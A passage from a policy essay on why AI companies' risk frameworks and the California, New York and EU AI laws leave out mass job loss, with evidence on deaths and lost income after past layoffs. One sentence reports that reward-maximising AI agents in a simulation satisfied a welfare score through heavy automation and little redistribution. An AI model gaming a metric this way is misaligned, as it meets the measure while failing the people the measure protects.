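This justifies leaving job loss out of a programme of technical research, but not out of a company's risk assessment, which can identify dangers that engineers can't fix. Google DeepMind is concerned that automated AI research could reduce society's ability to manage AI, and its framework names structural risks as one of the ways this could lead to severe harm. But the framework sets no separate threshold for structural risks, and its glossary doesn't define the term. It therefore doesn't cover a structural risk that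 arises from ordinary office automation.

In *Taxonomy of Risks Posed by Language Models* (2022), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them then at DeepMind, included rising inequality and worse job quality among the harms they expected from these models.

### Grading the exclusions

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI checked how well companies justify their choices. They graded the frameworks of twelve developers from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two other researchers reviewed the scores for consistency. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase like "may consider". The researchers graded only what the frameworks contained, so a company with careful practices but a vague framework would score badly.

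Every developer scored poorly overall. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers describe their standard as aspirational and don't expect a young industry to meet all of it.

One criterion is whether a developer clearly documents the risks it excludes and justifies excluding them. A good justification would cite scientific literature, published threat modelling or named outside experts. Developers could earn further credit by saying what would lead them to start tracking an excluded risk. OpenAI scored 50%, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, and Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere scored 10%. Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and Naver scored zero.

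OpenAI and Meta had published criteria for including a risk, but the researchers found that neither explained why the excluded categories did not meet them. Cohere said it left out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because the research on them was too immature, but it still scored only 10%.

These grades show a general weakness, but they aren't evidence about jobs specifically. The researchers expected developers to cover cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, including autonomous AI research, and asked for justification only if one of those was missing. A company could therefore get full marks on this criterion without mentioning employment, which is a little surprising because the researchers cite Weidinger's taxonomy as an example of the literature developers should draw on. Since the grading, Microsoft and xAI have expanded their lists to include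 all the expected domains, which would probably raise their scores without changing how they treat jobs.

### Where the lists came from

At least three things could explain why the lists are similar. The companies may have reached the same conclusion by the same argument, copied each other, or based their lists on promises they made to governments.

The best-known promises are in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Microsoft and fifteen other companies made these pledges that May. Microsoft traces its framework to them, and Amazon and Meta have also linked theirs to Seoul. Governments also issued a statement at the summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example of a severe risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in late 2023,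 so the approach began before Seoul. The summit seems to have turned the practice of a few companies into something that more than a dozen felt obliged to do.

Developers have copied some of their wording and criteria from one another. xAI's 2026 framework warns of manipulative models "potentially being misused in ways that could reasonably result in large scale harm", the exact words Google DeepMind had published two months earlier. OpenAI, as noted above, took some of its criteria from Meta. Companies also had help from the same outsiders. Amazon thanks METR for comments on its framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* sets out the components that twelve developers' policies share. Copying makes the documents easier for outsiders to compare, but it also carries over any gaps in the original.

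The Frontier Model Forum published the shared argument in 2025, when all its members already had frameworks, and described its report as a survey of what they had in common. The argument may still be a good one, but it is weak evidence of why companies originally left jobs out of their frameworks.

Recent changes to the lists can be traced more clearly to regulation. In December 2025, xAI (2025) discussed two broad categories, malicious use and loss of control, and referred to California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. Six months later, xAI listed four domains and credited the EU's code of practice. Microsoft cites the EU code and new laws in California and New York as background to its decision to add manipulation and loss of control. Neither company reports finding that manipulation had become more dangerous. If this pattern holds, developers are more likely to add employment to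 their frameworks in response to a legal requirement than to economists' arguments.

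## How laws and public assessments define the risks to be assessed

Developers' lists of risks seem to change when the law changes, so the wording of the law matters. California and New York define catastrophic risk in almost identical terms, which exclude job loss on any scale. The European Union's definition of systemic risk is much broader and could include job loss, although the EU's code of practice names only four risks that every signatory must assess.

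A single example can be used to compare the three laws. Suppose an AI company releases a model that is good at routine office work. Over the next two years, 5,000 employers use this model or a rival's to replace a total of 500,000 workers. The employers act lawfully, the software works as advertised, and nobody is physically attacked. If the workers each earned $50,000 a year and none found another job, they would lose $25 billion a year in pay.

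This loss averages about 21,000 jobs a month, which is modest for an economy the size of the United States and a small fraction of ordinary layoffs. California and New York leave it out for reasons that have almost nothing to do with its size, though a legislature could sensibly exclude it as too small.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, mainly covers companies that train the largest models and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

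AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, gives the definition in full. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

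- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The job cuts meet the definition's opening requirements that the harm be foreseeable and that the model materially contribute to it. Altman and Amodei have both said publicly that AI will eliminate jobs, so their companies could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. A model can also materially contribute to a loss without being its only cause.

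The cuts also look large enough to reach $1 billion, since 20,000 lost jobs paying $50,000 a year would do so and the example has 25 times as many. But the law requires a loss of property. It counts intangible property, which would presumably include a patent or the money in a bank account. It's much harder to say that a worker owns a job her employer can end at any time, or wages she hasn't yet earned. An earlier draft of the bill referred to "damage to rights in money or property", according to the California State Assembly's analysis. That wording might have helped someone with two years left on a fixed contract, but most American workers have no such contract.

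The law also says that a fall in the value of shares is not a loss of property. If the new model reduced the market value of outsourcing companies by $20 billion, none of that would count. The more natural reading is that legislators were thinking of theft and destruction and didn't want to make developers responsible for losses caused by competition, though a lawyer might argue that other financial losses count because the legislature excluded only shares.

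The single-incident rule is another obstacle, because 5,000 employers made the cuts over two years. Someone could reply that the model's release was a single incident and that all the cuts followed from it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made this easier to argue.

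The argument fails anyway because California's definition covers only listed kinds of conduct, and a model that settles insurance claims isn't building a weapon, committing a crime or escaping anyone's control. Even if California dropped the single-incident rule and counted lost wages as property, this list would still exclude the loss of the 500,000 jobs, or of 50 million.

A company that played down its own forecast of job losses wouldn't break SB 53's rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, but an economist whose managers suppressed a study of job displacement would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which might not cover the case.

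The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" is also unlikely to change through routine review. By January 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to do the same for "catastrophic risk".

SB 53 does mention workers elsewhere, in its provisions for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The 14-member group planning the cluster would include three representatives of labour organisations and would have to analyse the state's technology workforce. These provisions take effect only if the state funds them.

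*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the dilemma behind SB 53. Governments that regulate early may entrench bad policies, but those that wait may leave people exposed. California's solution was to require companies to produce evidence about AI risks that officials can check and later laws can build on. Legislators face much the same dilemma over jobs, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to produce evidence about AI's effects on them.

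### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's definition almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the single-incident requirement and the list of conduct. It also excludes falls in share prices. The 500,000 job cuts therefore fall outside this definition for the same reasons.

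The version of New York's RAISE Act signed in December instead used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that the RAISE bill, as it then stood, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. That is a stricter test of cause than California's, but job cuts might meet it more easily than a biological attack would. Some loss of office jobs is quite probable when a company sells software that does office work, whereas a company that sells a model to the public doesn't expect a customer to make a weapon with it.

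The amended act also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. In a case about displacement, the developer could argue that many employers, its competitors or the Federal Reserve were responsible.

New York's act leaves more room for revision than California's. It creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that must publish a yearly report from 2028, with any updates it recommends. The act does not limit those updates to which companies and models it covers, so the office could propose a new kind of harm.

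Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But in June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

### Systemic risk in the EU

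The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU's market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain from developer to user. The definition sets no minimum death toll or dollar loss, does not require a single incident, and does not list crimes.

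Suppose the 500,000 jobs are in the EU. Their loss fits the last condition well, because the developer sells access to its model to software firms, which sell claims-handling products to insurers, so one model replaces people in thousands of offices.

The condition about capabilities is harder to meet. If employers could have made half of the cuts with a cheap model from two years earlier, that half isn't specific to the most advanced models. A developer would have to count only the displacement that depends on newer abilities, such as working through a whole claim without help, and in practice it would be difficult to separate that displacement from the rest.

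It is also unclear whether 500,000 job losses would affect society as a whole. They would raise the number of unemployed people in the EU, roughly 13 million, by about 4%. Ten million job losses would be a much clearer case. Since the act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, a developer ought to consider the larger outcome too, even if it thinks the smaller one is more likely.

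Recital 110 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, part of the explanatory text that precedes the law's articles, supports a broad reading of systemic risk. It lists harm to "public and economic security" among the possible risks and states that the list is not exhaustive.

Developers of the most advanced models have had duties under the act since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Many rely on a code, drafted for the Commission by independent experts, to show how they meet those duties. The experts' *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs* describes the code as a voluntary tool, so developers can comply with the law in other ways.

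The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of these covers job cuts caused by AI.

But a signatory must also look for other systemic risks, starting with a list of risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to economic security and public mental health, and risks from the concentration of power. Employment isn't among the examples, but a signatory that took economic security seriously could hardly avoid considering it.

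The signatory then examines each risk on its list. Besides the conditions in the act, the code suggests six features that make a risk more likely to be systemic. Job displacement has at least two, because it increases with a model's capabilities and with its reach. It may also set off other harms and be hard to reverse. However, displacement over two years is fairly slow, and it doesn't depend on a few people being able to do disproportionate damage, at least if employers are seen as the people responsible.

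The signatory then decides whether the risk is systemic. If it decides that job loss is systemic, it has to write scenarios, gather evidence, estimate the risk and judge whether it is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, the code calls for safety or security measures and another assessment. As with the developers' own thresholds, the signatory might then have to withhold its model to complete the process. That gives it a strong incentive to decide that job loss isn't systemic.

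OpenAI and xAI list only the four specified risks. They may have considered employment and rejected it for good reasons, but they don't explain the omission in their published frameworks.

The results for the example are these:

| Part of the definition | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Large enough, if lost pay counts | No figure; 500,000 jobs may be too few |
| Kind of harm | Probably fails, because unearned pay isn't property | Could qualify as harm to society as a whole |
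| Event | Fails the single-incident rule | No such rule |
| What the model does | Fails: no weapon, crime or escape | Must depend on the most advanced capabilities |
| Result | Excluded, however many jobs go | The developer should consider it but may decide that it isn't systemic |

Even in the EU, the layoffs wouldn't normally count as a "serious incident", the AI Act's term for events such as deaths, major disruption to infrastructure and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

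### Thousands of employers and many models

There is a good argument for keeping job displacement out of laws like these. A developer can be expected to control what its model does, but 500,000 job cuts result from thousands of decisions by other people. One employer might have bought the developer's new model, another might have bought a rival's, and a third might have been planning to cut staff anyway. It is therefore unclear what any one developer would report.

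There are three reasonable ways to count the job cuts attributable to the company in the example, and they give very different numbers. Suppose the company supplied 30% of the AI that the 5,000 employers used, and half of the cuts would have happened without any AI. Its share of all the cuts is 150,000 jobs, and its share of the cuts that AI caused is 75,000. But if it had never released the model, most of its customers would have bought a competitor's, so withholding the model might have saved almost no jobs.

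*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews how researchers have classified such dangers. One scheme it mentions has a category for "diffusion of responsibility", and another separates decisive existential risks from accumulative ones. Laws with a single-incident rule are much better suited to decisive risks.

*The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) argues that mass displacement emerges from many AI deployments that each comply with the rules, so rules that examine one system at a time can never detect it. Kandasamy, an independent researcher, surveyed 32 laws, standards and company policies and found none with a measurable, enforceable limit on harm to the wider economy. The AI Act treats the use of AI in hiring as high-risk, but this concerns whether the software treats applicants fairly, so a firm could meet every requirement and still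 eliminate thousands of jobs.

This seems right as a description of the rules, but it doesn't follow that developers should be liable for unemployment. To impose liability, a court has to choose one of the three numbers above, or something like them, and make somebody pay. A risk assessment can start from the total. Each company then contributes what it knows about whether the AI industry as a whole is likely to cut 500,000 jobs or 50 million.

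Insurance regulators already do something similar. California's 2025 Insurance and Climate Risk Market Intelligence Act (*California Insurance Code*) requires larger insurers to report each year on their reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves) and on the models they use to estimate losses from catastrophes (GovBuddy, *SB 495*, 2025). The state can ask for an insurer's data even if that insurer has not caused a disaster. It needs reports from many companies because one insurer's figures can't show how well the whole market would cope.

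Bank stress tests are another precedent. The Federal Reserve estimates how much each large US bank would lose in the same hypothetical recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10%, the same level as in the middle tier of Anthropic's economic framework. The comparison is imperfect because a stress test measures how a recession would affect a bank, while a labour assessment would measure how AI companies together might affect everyone else.

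Greenhouse gases are closer in that respect. A single power station has almost no effect on the climate, but governments can add up the tonnes of carbon dioxide from all of them. Displacement has no equally good unit. The best substitute may be the amount of work that customers hand over entirely to AI. If four developers found that their models did 10%, 8%, 5% and 2% of the work of American claims handlers, none of them would see much cause for alarm, but a regulator with all four figures would know that AI was doing a quarter of the work.

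That still wouldn't show how many claims handlers had lost their jobs, since insurers might be settling more claims with the same staff. But a government would know where to look for job losses, and nobody would have to decide which developer was to blame.

Kandasamy goes further and proposes legal limits. The proposed score multiplies measures of people's agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so a very low value for one drags down the whole score. Governments would then set an upper limit on automation and lower limits on redistribution and employment. But in Kandasamy's own simulation, AI agents trained to maximise their rewards satisfied the score with extensive automation and little redistribution. Kandasamy concludes that redistribution needs a separate minimum. The result is also a reason for caution about putting any single number into law. And a national limit wouldn't determine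 who must act when the country exceeds it.

### Public assessments that include jobs

Governments and researchers have been more willing than developers to include employment in general assessments of AI risk. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts with the backing of some 30 governments, includes it in both the 2025 and 2026 editions. The report lists labour market effects under systemic risks, a category separate from malicious use and malfunctions.

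The 2025 edition concluded that general-purpose AI was "likely to transform a range of jobs and displace workers". It added that the effects could be particularly severe if AI agents became able to complete longer sequences of tasks without supervision. That condition is no longer hypothetical, because some people now give OpenAI's Codex day-long tasks.

The 2026 edition expresses confidence that AI will automate many kinds of mental work, but much less confidence about how this will affect employment. Some of the economists it cites expect new jobs to make up for the losses, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. At the time of writing, its experts saw no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The report gives no probability for mass unemployment. It shows that an assessment can include a risk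 without first establishing how large it is.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) separates employment further from catastrophic risk. The report, prepared for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and others, divides AI risks into five areas. It places employment under "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", where effects accumulate gradually. "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" is a separate area that mainly covers loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

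Qiao and colleagues recommend different responses for different areas. For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend testing before release, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. For effects that build up slowly and leave more time to intervene, they recommend continued monitoring and early adjustment. The second approach is sensible for most job loss, but it depends on the harm being slow. Their definition of catastrophic risk is based on how widespread and irreversible the consequences are, not how quickly they arrive. A permanent loss of the value of human work could be both gradual and irreversible, which would put it in two areas at once.

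The *Risk consequence guidance table* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, part of a tool for assessing the impact of AI, describes damage to business that leads to "bankruptcies, major job losses, and a lasting negative impact on the economy". It lists this alongside irreversible damage to ecosystems, so officials can assess unemployment and physical harm together without first converting both into dollars.

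The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes the fullest case for advance preparation in its 2025 paper *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*. It argues that a sudden loss of jobs to AI is now plausible enough that Europe should prepare for it, as it does for pandemics and energy supply interruptions without knowing whether they will happen. The centre doesn't predict mass displacement.

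Part of the centre's evidence is that forecasts differ widely. Daron Acemoglu thought AI could do only about 5% of jobs, McKinsey estimated that technology could automate up to 30% of American working hours by 2030, and economists at the bank ING estimated that 32% of European workers were at risk. These figures measure different things (jobs, hours of work and workers at risk), so they don't really conflict. The centre also concedes that EU unemployment had fallen to 5.8%, but replies that national statistics tend to lag behind what individual companies are doing.

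The centre wants the EU to run stress tests in which half of all knowledge work becomes automatable within three to five years, rather than the 20 to 25 years it says people commonly assume. Officials would ask whether unemployment benefits could cope if banks, law firms and government offices cut staff at once, how quickly colleges could replace courses that were no longer useful, and whether governments could still raise enough tax if profits rose sharply while employment fell.

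The 500,000 job cuts wouldn't put much strain on any of this, because the EU already supports far more unemployed people than that. The stress test is therefore useful mainly for shocks ten or twenty times as large. The centre says better social protection would serve Europe well even if the shock never came. That is plausible for a faster benefits system, which would help in any recession, but less so for a costly programme to retrain people in skills that nobody turns out to need.

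This kind of planning avoids most of the attribution problem, because a benefits office needs to know how many people will apply, but not whose software replaced them. However, it requires nothing of developers, who know sooner than officials what new models can do.

### Counting the jobs

In the United States, a separate proposal would use employment law to track job losses from AI. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. As introduced, the bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on how AI had affected their workforce. They would have to count the people laid off because of AI, the people hired because of it, the people being retrained, and the vacancies they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results. The bill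 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The count of unfilled vacancies may be the most valuable part, because layoff figures miss the graduates whom no firm hires.

Much of the current evidence of AI job losses comes from what employers choose to announce. Employers attributed about 55,000 US layoffs to AI in 2025, up from about 4,000 in 2023, Kandasamy reports. It's hard to know how much of the increase is real, because firms may have become more eager to mention AI. To get more systematic answers, New York has since 2025 included a box on its mass layoff form for employers to tick if automation was a reason.

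Mandatory reports would be more complete, but employers would still decide which job cuts to attribute to AI. If half of the 5,000 employers in the example feared bad publicity and called their cuts a reorganisation, official figures might include only 250,000 of the 500,000 cuts.

The information would also come late, because an insurer would report the claims handler's dismissal up to three months after she had left. Anthropic has proposed that governments make developers report how customers use their models, which could give an earlier signal. Neither kind of report would require anyone to estimate how bad job losses might become.

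## What past mass job losses did to lives and politics

Nobody has yet observed mass displacement by AI, so estimates of its severity have to rely on evidence from earlier job losses. The best-studied cases are American job losses among factory workers in the early 1980s, in towns that competed with Chinese imports after 2000, and during the Great Depression and the recession of 2007–2009. The findings can seem contradictory, because people who lose long-held jobs tend to die sooner, yet death rates in the whole population usually fall when unemployment rises.

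### Workers who lost long-held jobs

In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) followed about 21,600 Pennsylvania men who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. They matched the state's wage records to national death records up to 2006. They classed a man as displaced if he left his firm between 1980 and 1986 and its workforce had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak. About a third of the men met this definition.

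In the first years after losing their jobs, these men died at a rate 50–100% higher than expected. The gap then narrowed, but 20 years later their yearly risk of death was still 10–15% higher. If the extra risk lasts until death, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy, while a man displaced near retirement age would lose little.

The job losses themselves probably caused most of the extra deaths. Firms might have dismissed their least healthy workers first, but a firm that cuts a third of its staff can't be very selective, and many of these firms had union or seniority rules that limited their choice further. The economists also compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including the men who kept their jobs, with similar workers at stable firms, and still found a rise in death rates.

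Earnings followed a similar path, falling by about 40% in the year after displacement and remaining about 15% below the expected level 11 years later. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower average earnings could explain half to three quarters of the long-run rise in mortality, though they don't treat this as proof of cause. If the link is causal, wage insurance or a generous pension might save lives as well as protect incomes. European studies weakly support this idea. Researchers found extra deaths after job loss in Norway and Sweden but none in Finland, and European workers often have universal health insurance and lose less pay.

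Death is the most extreme harm of job loss. The economist Ann Huff Stevens also lists less stable work, more divorce and fewer children among displaced workers, and worse health, schooling and job prospects for their children.

### Towns exposed to Chinese imports

Displacement can also harm a whole region, including people who never worked for the firms that closed. In their 2013 paper *The China Syndrome*, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets across the United States by how much their industries competed with Chinese goods. To separate the effect of China's growth from changes in American demand, they used China's exports to other rich countries. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. The areas that lost factories also had higher unemployment, lower wages and more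 people on disability benefits.

Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, studied how competition from China affected deaths in US counties. In 2000, the United States permanently guaranteed China the low tariffs that Congress had previously renewed each year. The guarantee exposed some counties to much more competition than others because they specialised in products whose tariffs would have jumped if Congress had refused to renew. Fatal drug overdoses then rose in the exposed counties relative to the rest, specifically among white people. The rise coincided with worsening local job markets, and it remained when Pierce and Schott allowed for earlier trends in mortality and for state laws on opioids.

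The effect on total deaths is less clear. An earlier draft by Pierce and Schott (2016) reported more suicides and related deaths in the exposed counties, but fewer fatal heart attacks. Autor, Dorn and Hanson later found that mortality rose among young men relative to young women in places with more job losses from Chinese imports, but this doesn't show that total deaths increased either.

### Falling death rates in recessions

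In 2000, the economist Christopher Ruhm reported that death rates in US states tended to fall when unemployment rose. Later studies found the same in Canada and several European countries, but the pattern weakened in the United States over the following decades.

In *Lives versus Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025) studied how the Great Recession of 2007–2009 affected death rates. They compared 741 local labour markets in the US, some where unemployment rose a lot and others where it rose less. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the death rate fell by 0.5%. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points on average, which implies 2.3% fewer deaths a year. The effect seems to have lasted at least ten years, though the later estimates are much less certain.

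Most of the more than 300 experts the economists surveyed did not expect this. Half predicted that the recession had raised mortality, and only 27% predicted a fall.

About three quarters of the people whose deaths the recession averted were 65 or older, most of whom did not have jobs. Heart disease and other cardiovascular conditions accounted for almost half of the reduction. Cancer deaths did not change. If deaths from every cause had fallen, the reduction might only have reflected people moving away uncounted. Ruhm originally explained the reduction by arguing that people with less work take better care of themselves. Finkelstein and colleagues find little evidence for that and more for cleaner air, since everyone nearby breathes less pollution when factories and traffic slow down. They estimate that cleaner air explains at least a fifth of the reduction in deaths, and possibly all of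 it.

Their method cannot detect harm the recession did equally across the whole country, such as the effect of the stock market crash on people's savings. But it is much better than comparing rich and poor places at one point in time. *Inequalities in US Life Expectancy by Area Unemployment Level, 1990–2010* found that people in areas with at least 9% unemployment lived 3.8 years less than people in areas with under 3%. Poverty, poor schools and bad health can cause unemployment as well as result from it, so job loss may explain very little of that gap.

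### The Great Depression

Mild recessions might lower mortality while severe ones raise it. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years that found roughly this pattern. The Great Depression is therefore an important case, but it doesn't fit the pattern very well.

In *Life and death during the Great Depression*, Tapia Granados and Diez Roux (2009) report that US life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1932. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because mortality was unusually high in 1929. But they found the same pattern throughout the 1920s and 1930s. Deaths peaked in years of strong growth, such as 1923 and 1936–1937, and also fell in the slumps of 1921 and 1938. Suicides increased during the Depression but made up less than 2% of all deaths.

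David Stuckler and colleagues challenged this reading in 2011 with data on 30 causes of death in 114 US cities between 1929 and 1937. They used bank failures to identify the places the Depression hit hardest. Their main conclusion is the headline of LSHTM's press release, *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA*. But they also found no mortality crisis, and argued that the effect of hard times on health depends mainly on how governments respond.

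They suggest that the New Deal and Prohibition may have protected people, but the New Deal began in 1933 and can't explain the earlier gains. Still, neither study supports the common assumption that a depression must kill many people, at least in a country that avoids famine and war.

### Why both findings can be true

A hypothetical county has 200,000 people, of whom 100,000 are in the labour force and 2,000 die each year. A recession puts 5,000 people out of work. At a normal death rate of 0.3% a year, 15 of them would have died anyway. If their risk doubles, 30 die, which is 15 more. Unemployment has risen by five points, so the estimate from the Great Recession implies that deaths in the whole county fall by 2.5%, or 50. Deaths among everyone else must therefore fall by 65. Most of the people who survive because of the recession are old and have weak hearts.

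The two groups of unemployed people also differ. Sullivan and von Wachter studied men who had worked for years at one firm, a small share of the people an ordinary recession affects. Many others lose some hours, or a job they didn't expect to keep, and soon recover. They lose little lifetime income and gain some free time. By contrast, steelworkers who lost well-paid jobs often went back to full-time work for less money.

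Job losses from AI might not bring the same fall in deaths. The air gets cleaner in a recession because the economy produces less. In Anthropic's worst scenario, though, output reaches a record even as jobs disappear, and the data centres that run AI need electricity. Fewer people would commute, but there's no good reason to expect a general fall in pollution. The displaced workers could suffer as much as those in Pennsylvania without anyone else getting the usual benefit of cleaner air.

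A second finding supports the same conclusion. In the Great Recession, deaths fell only among people with no education beyond high school. Among people with more education, who include most office workers, the estimated effect was a slight increase in deaths, close to zero and very uncertain.

The China shock may also be a better comparison than a recession, because the lost factory jobs mostly didn't return. Deaths from suicide, liver disease and drug poisoning fell in the areas that the Great Recession hit hardest, but overdoses rose in the areas most exposed to Chinese competition. Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who coined the phrase "deaths of despair", attribute such deaths to disadvantage that builds up over a long time rather than to a sudden drop in income. If they are right, the greatest danger to health from AI would be a slow decline in people's prospects, which might barely affect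 the unemployment rate.

### An estimate of deaths

Suppose AI displaces one million workers whose normal death rate is 0.3% a year. About 3,000 of them would have died in the next year anyway. A 50–100% rise in that rate would mean 1,500 to 3,000 extra deaths.

By 2000–2006, the death rate among the Pennsylvania men who had not been displaced had risen to about 1% a year because they were older. A 10–15% increase on that rate means 1,000 to 1,500 extra deaths a year per million displaced workers, two decades after they lost their jobs. A million workers displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 million years of life in total, the same loss as if roughly 29,000 to 43,000 people had died at 40 with 35 years left to live.

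The recession studies, by contrast, imply that deaths would fall. If all one million people stayed unemployed, the US unemployment rate would rise by about 0.6 points and total deaths would fall by about 0.3%, or some 9,000 of the roughly 3.1 million US deaths each year. That figure already includes any extra deaths among the unemployed.

I would be wrong to average the two, and so would any risk assessor, because they measure different things. 

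The Pennsylvania figures may also apply poorly to young office workers. The study covered only men, who were in their thirties on average and had at least six years of service, often in steel or other heavy industry. They lost their jobs in a severe regional recession. A 24-year-old in a claims department has a much lower risk of death to begin with. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a million such workers would suffer 500 to 1,000 extra deaths in the first year. They also have less seniority to lose and more time to start again.

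But being young doesn't fully protect people. In Pennsylvania, the percentage rise in mortality was largest among men under 45, who had the most years of lower earnings ahead of them. Finkelstein and colleagues also cite research showing that people who enter the labour market in a recession have higher mortality decades later. That research is the best available evidence on graduates who don't get hired, and it suggests that counting deaths in only the first few years would miss most of the damage.

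### An estimate of lost income

In March 2026, Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, published *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, which indexes the American jobs most at risk from AI. It estimates that 9.3 million of the 151 million jobs it covers are at risk over two to five years, with a range from 2.7 million if firms adopt AI slowly to 19.5 million if they adopt it fast. The corresponding loss of income is between $200 billion and $1.5 trillion a year, with a middle estimate of $757 billion.

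The range is wide partly because projected job losses in some occupations depend heavily on the speed of adoption. In 33 of these occupations, which together employ 4.9 million workers, the projected share of jobs lost varies from under 10% to over 40% depending on that speed.

Digital Planet's *Methodology* combines three existing scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI, then estimates how much of that exposure will turn into job loss. In its calculations, each additional percentage point of automation eliminates 0.75% of jobs. This is a strong assumption, since firms sometimes hire more workers when their existing workers become more productive.

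The researchers also leave out any new jobs that AI creates, because they consider the evidence on those too thin. The $757 billion total works out to about $81,000 for each of the 9.3 million lost jobs, which looks like a full salary. The total is therefore the pay from those jobs, and it would equal workers' actual losses only if none of them found other work.

As a rough correction, the table applies Sullivan and von Wachter's results to the three Tufts scenarios: pay 40% lower in the first year and 15% lower a decade later, and a death rate 50–100% above the normal 0.3%.

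| | Slow adoption | Middle estimate | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 2.7 million | 9.3 million | 19.5 million |
| Full pay of those jobs, per year | $200 billion | $757 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Lost pay in the first year | $80 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| Lost pay a decade later, per year | $30 billion | $110 billion | $225 billion |
| Extra deaths in the first year | 4,000–8,000 | 14,000–28,000 | 29,000–59,000 |

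The corrected losses are still large, and they could be too low. The earnings figures come from men who had at least some paid work in Pennsylvania every year, so they omit those who gave up looking. And if AI displaced 19.5 million people within five years, each would face far more competition for the remaining jobs than a Pennsylvanian steelworker did. The estimate of deaths, however, is probably too high for a young workforce, for the reasons above.

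### From unemployment to extremism and war

The direct deaths in the table are far fewer than those in a world war, so the strongest case for treating mass unemployment as a catastrophic risk may be political. Germany is the obvious example. The Nazi party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, when more than five million Germans were out of work.

Several studies have tried to find out how much of this the economy explains. In 2013, Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke examined elections in 28 countries between the world wars. Far-right parties that opposed the political system gained votes in hard times, but they gained more from slumps that governments allowed to continue than from a single bad year. The effect was greatest in countries with a short history of democracy, an existing extremist party, and electoral rules that let small parties enter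 parliament easily.

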